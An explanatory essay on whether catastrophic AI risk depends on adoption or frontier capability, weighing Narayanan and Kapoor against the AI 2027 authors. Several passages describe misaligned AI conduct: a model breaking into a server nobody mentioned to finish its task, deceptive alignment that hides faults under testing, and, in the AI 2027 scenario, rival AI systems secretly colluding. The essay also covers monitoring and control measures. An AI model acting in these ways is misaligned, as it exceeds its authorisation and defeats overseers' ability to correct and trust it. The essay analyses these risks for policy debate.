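# Does Catastrophic AI Risk Depend on How Widely AI Is Adopted or on What the Most Capable Systems Can Do?

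## What the question is and where it came from

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as electricity and water, or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers disagree about what increases that risk. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue that AI does good and harm through its use, that institutions adopt it slowly, and that society therefore has time to respond. Their critics argue that AI becomes dangerous once a system is capable enough, even if only one company or criminal group has it.

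The two claims are harder to compare than they look because both sides talk about AI spreading, which can happen in several ways, some much faster than others. Following one model outwards from the company that built it makes the differences easier to see.

### From a laboratory to the rest of society

Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. It is very good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's web page *Claude Project Glasswing*, this skill follows from a more general ability to understand and change complicated programs. The public had no access to Mythos Preview before April 2026, but the model already had this skill. It is an example of frontier capability, which means what the most advanced AI systems can do, whether or not their makers have released them.

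A company can also use a model itself before it has any customers. Deployment covers both this in-house use, called internal deployment, and use by outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". That claim is compatible with a disaster that begins inside a laboratory if the laboratory's own use of its models counts as deployment, but not if only release to customers counts.

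In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic's eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. In June the company announced that it would expand the project to around 200 organisations, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

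Two hundred organisations would barely change the result of a survey of how many firms use AI. But some of them write software that runs on a large share of the world's computers, so when one of them repairs a flaw, many people who have never used the model benefit. A count of users can therefore badly understate how many people a capability affects, and the same could be true when an attacker uses it.

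Anthropic next launched a successor in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the general public can use Fable 5 within built-in limits, according to the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. The later pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can buy Fable, but its safeguards block or weaken its help in risky areas such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted get Mythos. The price has also dropped, from $25 for a million input tokens (word fragments) with Mythos Preview to $8 with Mythos 5.2. Most customers therefore can't get the model to do everything it is capable of.

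Then others obtain the same ability. A customer may find a way round Fable's safeguards, a rival may train an equally good model, or a thief may copy the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company may also publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. These are all forms of proliferation, which is growth in the number of actors who can obtain a capability, whether or not any institution has changed how it works. Some forms are easier to reverse than others. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, then restored it to a set of American organisations once the US government approved, but nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

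Adoption is narrower. It is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. A hospital that is allowed to buy Fable may never do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published with the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that adoption concerns use, not availability, since people need time to change their habits even when a product is free and online.

Suppose, though, that a bank does adopt the model and uses it to check its own code. The model flags several hundred possible flaws. Staff must confirm each one, write a repair, test it against systems that may be thirty years old, and find a night to install it. If the bank changes nothing else, it has only a long list of flaws. To benefit, it must reorganise its maintenance, hire or retrain staff, and perhaps renegotiate with suppliers who are slow to fix their products. Its regulators may have to rewrite rules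 that assume a few urgent repairs a month. This wider process, in which adoption spreads and firms, habits and laws change to fit the technology, is called diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path somewhat differently, into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, hosted by the World Bank, illustrate four similar stages with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization". The scheme suits economists asking how a new method comes to raise output, but it has no stage for proliferation. The theft of a copy of Mythos, the event that a security official would worry about most, would change nothing in the third or fourth stage.

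### Two meanings of "diffusion"

The word "diffusion" is especially confusing because writers use it for both the spread of access to AI and changes in institutions. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with some of their critics for Asterisk in November 2025, uses it both ways. In one passage, the signatories want governments to track "the progress and diffusion of AI capabilities", partly for national security reasons. Here the word most naturally refers to who has obtained which capabilities. In the next passage, they welcome the diffusion of AI into the economy, meaning that firms adopt AI products and learn to use them.

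Diffusion in the first sense can be very fast, since a company can switch on a new feature for hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, while diffusion in the second sense can take decades. People who say that AI is diffusing at record speed and people who say that it is diffusing slowly may therefore both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor complain about this confusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that deployment is not diffusion and that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what.

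That seems correct for economic effects, but it is disputed for catastrophic risk. "The danger depends on diffusion" is close to what the critics believe if "diffusion" means that more people can obtain a hacking tool. The claim is quite different if "diffusion" means that banks and hospitals have rebuilt themselves around AI. Using "proliferation" for access and "diffusion" for institutional change removes most of the ambiguity.

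### Misuse, misalignment and catastrophe

A model that finds security flaws could do harm in more than one way. A criminal might ask it for a route into a hospital's network and get one. This is misuse, in which a person uses AI with ill intent. Or an honest engineer might ask it to test one server, and the model might break into a second that nobody had mentioned because doing so helped it finish the task. This is misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish accidents, in which the system fails to work as its designers intended. Accidents are sometimes hard to tell from misalignment in practice, but misuse is easier to separate because it depends on whether a person meant harm.

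Most misuse and most misalignment fall far short of catastrophe. A gang that empties one company's accounts commits a serious crime, but the harm is limited. If the same method shut down electricity across several countries in winter, and kept it off, that would be a catastrophe in the sense used here. The dispute is about what conditions must hold before such a catastrophe becomes likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat entrenched bias, lost jobs, inequality, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance as a separate category of harm. They think these deserve more attention than catastrophe if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Few would deny that these harms depend on adoption, since they build up as people and organisations use AI. People disagree most about the role of adoption in sudden disasters.

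### How the debate arose

Two texts published in April 2025 framed this question. One of them, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 April and tells a month-by-month story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. In the story, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-2, which might be able to break into servers and install copies of itself there. The company withholds it from the public, and only a small circle knows its full abilities when Chinese spies steal it. Hardly anyone has adopted the model when it first becomes a threat. The title led some readers to take 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level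 AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

*AI as Normal Technology* came out the same month. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures, and that its larger effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Commentators soon paired the two texts. The political scientists' keynote that became *Understanding AI as a social technology* mentions that the journalist Ezra Klein used them to represent two different views of AI.

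Later in 2025, the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that many institutions will adopt AI slowly, but argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, above all the AI laboratories, along with government and the military. On this view, we can learn little from the average firm's caution. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their guide and added that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader could coherently accept the economic arguments and doubt the safety ones.

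Some of the opponents met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. This led to a joint statement in November. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply, and that such systems would not be normal at all if they arrived within a decade. They also agreed that a rapid and secret rise in capability inside a company would be dangerous, a notable concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, who locate risk in deployment. They still disagreed about how likely all this was. Three of the *AI 2027* writers gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

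On 6 May 2026, a month after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the American journalist Derek Thompson took the position that the guide had called coherent. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) found that the economic evidence mostly fitted the normal-technology account. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace. But he doubted that the account held for safety. AI seemed abnormal to him because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers do not foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary rules to keep some products off the market.

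Narayanan and Kapoor answered within weeks in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They pointed out that Thompson had left those rules vague. They also made explicit a point that readers of the first essay could easily miss, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They said their case about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability) and on resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover). Slow diffusion supports their forecast for jobs but does much less to support their view of cyberattacks.

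The answer affects who should regulate AI. If danger grows with use, the natural regulators are the bodies that already supervise use, such as medical regulators, aviation authorities and bank supervisors, and each country can do much of the work alone. If danger depends on capability, those bodies would act too late, because a few companies make the important decisions before anyone else has the model. Only the governments with power over those companies can then intervene in time, and people in other countries bear a risk they have no vote on, which is the usual argument for international agreements. Proliferation makes it harder for any government to succeed alone. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restricting access delays the spread of a capability by a few months at most, and how much that delay helps depends on how much damage a handful of early users could do.

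## The argument that danger arrives with deployment

In their April 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor approach the dangers of AI through economic history. They explain why new technology changes working life so slowly before discussing accidents, misuse and misalignment.

### Speed limits between an idea and its effects

At each of their four stages, from invention to diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor find something that slows the process down.

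Narayanan and Kapoor rely least on delays in invention. The cost of computing power slows invention, as does researchers' tendency to herd around popular ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, so that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, has no single starting point. But they say their argument would hold even if invention sped up without limit, because it rests on delays at later stages.

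Turning a method into a dependable product takes longer, especially where mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies try harder roads, which supplied data that improved the driving. This took more than two decades because developers could safely expand the trials only a little each round. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system can do a task but not dependably enough for anyone to rely on it. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to learn each trade, and sometimes each firm, separately.

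Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about the third stage, adoption, is their earlier research, which listed about 50 ways that organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a large part of the reason. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also slow adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain the rule wherever the stakes are high.

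Their example for the last stage is Paul David's account of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power was widespread but did not show up in productivity figures. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

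In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander objected to the sepsis example. A hospital that buys such a tool must hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anybody. That is a good reason not to use the sepsis tool to judge how people adopt language models. The objection weakens the electricity example less, because the doctor with the chatbot still works in a hospital that nobody has reorganised.

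### From slow benefits to manageable dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this theory of economic growth to danger by claiming that risks, like benefits, arise mainly from deployment. If they are right, we can learn little about how fast danger grows from the speed of progress in the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor justify their view by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. As they describe it, people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) worry that rising capability will bring AI systems more and more power, and that people will then lose control. Those who fear this doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving the system aims that match its makers' intentions.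 Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let capability grow and limit the power that people give AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set threshold. It can also follow the rule of "least privilege", under which each program or person gets only the access that the job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do most of this out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They want regulators to cover the cases where self-interest fails.

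This is why deployment is so important to them. Deployment is when someone gives a system passwords, money or control of a machine, and that person can also refuse. The weak point is the assumption that a system gets power only when someone gives it, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers could get passwords that nobody meant it to have.

Their account of accidents follows the same pattern. They argue that companies that deploy AI carelessly tend to suffer for it, and their case study is the self-driving industry. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies are a counterexample. These companies underrated safety for years without suffering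 much for it, partly because it is far harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators introduced new curbs afterward. Safety rules have often come about this way, and it works well when society can survive the first disaster. They admit that some accidents could be much larger, for example if one company's AI agent ran almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They leave out military AI, which is a large omission because armed forces have strong reasons to hand over power to AI quickly.

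### Misuse and the phishing example

Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have.

Suppose a criminal wants to break into a large company through one of its employees. The criminal uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, and write each of them a convincing phishing email. Some reply with their passwords, which the criminal uses to enter the company's systems. A marketing department might ask for much the same help with every step except the last. The harm comes from how the criminal combines the steps, and only the criminal's own software contains that plan. The request for a persuasive email gives the model no way to distinguish phishing from advertising.

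Giving the model more information about its users could supply the missing context, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would violate the principle of least privilege and create a store of personal data that could be stolen. They see some value in refusals, which deter casual wrongdoers, but they place the main defences "downstream" of the model, at the points an attack must pass through to reach its victim. For phishing, these include filters that catch suspicious email, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Such defences developed over decades against human criminals, and they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent points are the purchase and screening of dangerous materials.

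Phishing suits this argument unusually well because nearly every step is innocent on its own. Some requests look dangerous from the start, such as one for a working attack on a power station's control software. The person asking may still be the engineer who protects the station, but the case for refusing is stronger, since a refusal would inconvenience a few legitimate users and might deny an attacker a great deal. The phishing example also depends on downstream defences. Large email providers have good filters, but a small hospital with old equipment may have no equivalent for other kinds of attack.

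### Misalignment and the word "speculative"

A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which gains control of the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and that ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and no one would put it in charge of a factory, let alone an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations routinely require a system to behave well in minor tasks before they trust it with major ones.

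Alexander replied with the example of Grok, the social network X's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update in the summer of 2025. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. But Grok wasn't in charge of anything that lives depended on, so the episode shows that one company was careless with a chatbot and doesn't show how a power company would behave.

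A harder problem is a system that behaves well in minor tasks because it is being tested, then badly once it has enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A trial period alone doesn't protect against it, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers already look for it in safety evaluations. Developers can also examine the inside of a system and use other AI systems to help detect deception. If these methods fail, the downstream defences against human attackers should also work against a misaligned AI.

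Alexander doubted that last step. He borrowed a joke from computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password protects against everyone except Mossad. Alexander thinks that a misaligned superhuman AI would belong with Mossad, and that even an agency with excellent computer security must worry about whether its own staff are spies. He accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, so the two sides differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and if they are right, the defenders can keep up.

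Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that the risk might really be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements removed the uncertainty. An analyst might put the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, but that risk isn't speculative in this sense, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened and more observation will not settle it. Misalignment is speculative in their view because it rests on assumptions about AI systems that research could confirm or refute.

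Alexander called the distinction incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and another quarter above 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0 or 100 percent, as with the asteroid. Alexander accepted that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but thought the difference was one of degree. He also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, a risk that is just as uncertain.

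He also argued that the distinction would lead to bad decisions even if it were sound. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other thought the worst cases unlikely because they depended on several unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries. Alexander thought that dismissing a risk as "speculative" repeated the second school's mistake. He conceded that some scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing, but said that great uncertainty is never a reason to act as though one were sure of being safe.

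The nuclear figures show that forecasters disagree about the size of the risk, but the definition covers risks that might be zero, and nobody who knows how many warheads exist thinks the risk of nuclear war is zero. So the category can survive the objection, but it is much less clear why the category should matter to someone who has to decide now. If a minister thinks a risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, that is equivalent, for a single decision, to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. Research is more valuable when the risk might be zero, because it might settle the question. But the astronomers knew that they had until 2032, and nobody has a date like that for AI.

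Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the minister's arithmetic because they hold that a probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They still recommended research, early warning systems and readiness to change course, so Alexander was wrong to infer from their essay that governments should ignore the risk. Classing the risk as speculative matters in practice when a precaution restricts people's freedom, as requiring a licence to build AI would. They think that a liberal state must justify such a restriction on grounds that reasonable people could not reject, and that a speculative risk is not enough.

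They answered Alexander in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that his response "mostly talks past us" and that they would not answer it point by point because they would probably talk past him in turn. Their examples of this problem were recursive self-improvement, the speed of diffusion, and whether AI can far exceed people at forecasting and persuasion. They did not include speculative risk, and they did not reply specifically to his points about nuclear war and the coronavirus. On self-improvement, they argued that AI cannot redesign its way past obstacles that lie outside it. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives.

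### How the position became more precise

The same guide explained why a reader could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument and doubt their safety argument. The two arguments share a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. The economic argument is that better AI does not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. The safety argument barely relies on slow adoption.

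They also said that many readers find their central thesis almost tautological. This is a problem when the thesis is applied to catastrophic risk, because even people who fear superintelligence would agree that an AI nobody runs harms nobody. The thesis becomes controversial only with the added claim that people have enough time to step in between a system's first use and serious harm.

In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight Institute, they addressed the case of an attacker, where there may be very little time, and based their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance and resilience instead of slow adoption. This was not a complete change of mind, because the 2025 essay had already argued that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and its case against restricting those tools depended on that balance.

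Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from the history of computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software vast numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. When worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) were new, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

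The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only finds where a program breaks. Someone still has to work out whether the flaw is useful and build an attack around it, and that work has kept most criminals from profiting. An AI agent that can also do these later steps would help unskilled attackers much more than a fuzzer does. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that such agents would upset the balance between attackers and defenders (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026).

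Separating the arguments makes it possible to list what each one needs.

| Part of the case | What has to be true | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and growth | Large effects require new products, habits and institutions, and better AI doesn't remove that requirement | AI that people can use profitably without reorganising anything |
| Accidents | Careless companies pay for their failures, and early failures are small enough to learn from | A company or an army whose first serious failure is a catastrophe |
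| Misuse | Attacks must pass through points that someone can defend, and defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers and act on it in time | Agents that attack faster than ordinary organisations can make repairs, or AI that replaces the hands-on skill needed for a biological weapon |
| Misalignment | AI has only the power that people give it, and faults show up in minor tasks or under inspection | A system that takes access nobody gave it, or that hides its faults until it has power |

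The misalignment row also depends on a system being tried on minor tasks before it gets access that could do harm. Hospitals and banks would usually do this, but an AI company may give a new model tools and computing power before any customer has tried it, just to find out what it can do. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their September 2026 essay that they had given too little attention to this period of development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

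## The argument that danger arrives with capability

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can accept their forecast that most hospitals, banks and factories will need decades to reorganise around AI, and still expect a catastrophe much sooner. A few actors with a dangerous capability may be enough to cause one, and in some versions of the argument a single actor is enough.

### The fastest adopters set the pace

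In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied only the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI changes the world. Some government archives still resist computers, but he thinks it matters more that the politician several levels above the archivist won office by being good at Twitter. He adds that doctors who use a chatbot without asking their hospital are not rare, citing a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

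He also rejects time spent as a measure of how much a technology matters, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. On the day *AI 2027* came out, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its new tariffs. The rates made little economic sense, but they matched what four popular chatbots recommended when asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The administration denied using AI and would not say who had done the calculation. If a staff member did take the formula from a chatbot, one session was enough to affect a large part of world trade.

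The AI Futures Project's case rests mainly on the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military, and the evidence about them is uneven. For government, Alexander cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but frequent use is little evidence of how much authority anyone has handed over. For the military, he points to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than the *AI 2027* story had imagined. The contracts are evidence that the military intends to use AI, but they don't establish what it will let the systems do. Alexander also notes that the military buys its most advanced AI from civilian companies, and he fears that governments will therefore hesitate to restrain those companies even when restraint would otherwise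 be wise.

The argument is strongest for AI companies' use of their own models. Few rules govern this use, the companies' staff are unusually good at it, and they don't have to wait for a finished product, so most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly apply. A chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August.

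### When one adopter is enough

Misalignment can become dangerous when the developer is the only adopter. In the AI Futures Project's account, recursive self-improvement begins when a company uses a finished model in its own AI research. At some point the resulting systems become far more capable than people, and because training methods are imperfect, they may have aims that nobody intended. This can happen before the company has sold anything. Such systems could then remove obstacles outside the laboratory, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

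Narayanan and Kapoor objected that AI will take over research gradually. Alexander agrees that there will be no sudden break, but says the face of Mount Everest is also gradual if one compares points a millimetre apart, and it is still dangerously steep. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better objection in the joint statement that the two sides published in Asterisk. They say that strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything people can) is a property of a system and its environment together, and they don't think a company can produce it in the laboratory by making language models bigger. They think the system would have to learn from the real world, no faster than the real world allows. If they are right, the developer can't be the only adopter, because many people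 would have to use the system before it became that capable, and some of them would notice trouble.

For misalignment, this disagreement matters more than how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI. But the objection applies to systems that are good at nearly everything, and a system good at only a few things might still do enormous harm. Hacking is a worrying candidate for such a skill because a laboratory can supply most of the practice itself, with clear feedback on whether code runs and whether an attack gets into a test network. Mythos Preview was skilled at finding software flaws before any outsider used it.

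Alexander also argues that the offence-defence balance, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to use to judge risks, breaks down if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on AI systems to protect them from each other, and the two systems secretly make a deal. Alexander admits in a footnote that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned. His argument therefore depends on alignment being so hard that nearly every developer fails at it. Nobody has established this, although developers who use similar methods could well make similar mistakes.

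The AI Futures Project also expects the large companies' systems to become dangerous long before open-source ones, so it is comfortable focusing on a few companies. People who worry mainly about misuse are concerned instead with how many hostile groups will eventually have dangerous capabilities.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic makes the concern about numbers clearer. Every figure in this example is invented, and none is an estimate of the real risk.

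Suppose that *n* groups are both hostile and capable, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each group then has a 99 percent chance of failing in a given year, so the chance that they all fail is 0.99^*n*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*. Now suppose that better defences halve each group's chance, to 0.5 percent.

| Hostile, capable groups | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe, at 1% each | The same, at 0.5% each |
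| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% |

Defences that halve each group's chance of success cut the risk posed by 100 groups from 63 to 39 percent. If the number of groups then doubles, the risk returns to 63 percent. More years of attempts raise the risk in the same way as more groups. Without the defences, ten groups that keep trying for ten years also have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

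Economic gain depends more on wide adoption than catastrophic risk does. Suppose a country has a million firms of equal size, and each produces 10 percent more once it reorganises around AI. If half of them reorganise, the country produces 5 percent more. If only 100 do, output rises by one part in 100,000, too little to show up in national statistics. With 100 hostile groups, however, a catastrophe within the year is more likely than not.

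Each group's 1 percent chance depends on capability, since a better system would raise it. The number *n* depends on proliferation, though it counts only groups that obtain the capability and want to use it for harm. The halving depends on hospitals, power companies and software makers adopting defences to find and repair their weaknesses. The calculation does not include the share of ordinary firms that use AI to write reports or answer customers.

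Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs but worsens this risk, because a hospital must go through its usual process to install a defence and an attacker has no such process. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to close this gap, but they accept in their 2026 Knight Institute essay that resilience requires action by far more people than nonproliferation does, and that the US federal government isn't known for being good at such work.

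The number of capable groups can also grow without anyone stealing or releasing a frontier model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes ways to get more out of an existing model. One is to give it more computing power while it works on a problem. With a technique of this kind, a small version of the open-weight model Qwen3 performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Another way is to build a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Building a good scaffold takes expertise, but anyone can copy it once the method is known. Goemans and colleagues say extra computing power can make up for a weaker model only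 within limits, so a gap remains, but it is narrower than the cost of training a frontier model would suggest.

The arithmetic leaves out shared causes, among other things. If 100 groups all depend on the same method, they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 1 percent a year, but when one happens, all 100 do. Uncertainty about the individual chance also makes the groups' outcomes correlated. Suppose that chance is the same for every group and is equally likely to be zero, because the attack doesn't work, or 2 percent. It still averages 1 percent, but the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe from 100 groups falls from 63 to about 43 percent. This matters for the argument about "speculative" risk, because research could reveal whether the yearly risk is zero or 87 percent.

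Treating every group as equally likely to cause a catastrophe also leaves out deterrence. A state may hold back because it fears retaliation, whereas a small group that nobody can trace has less to fear. The assumption therefore exaggerates the danger from states and may understate the danger from small groups. The first groups to get a capability are also probably the most competent, so the hundredth may have much less than a 1 percent chance. But better AI could make up for the lack of skill, and groups learn from one another's failures.

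These omissions could change the figures a great deal in either direction. But the average firm would still play no part in the calculation, which is the critics' main point about misuse.

### When wide adoption is itself the danger

The arithmetic also treats society as equally robust every year. A third group of writers doubts this and thinks wide adoption could itself lead to catastrophe by making society fragile or people unnecessary.

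In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

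Her example is set in 2040, when AI systems run much of daily life. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust any source of news riot and resist attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

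Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread between economies, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. She wants many sector regulators to share data about accumulating harms, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

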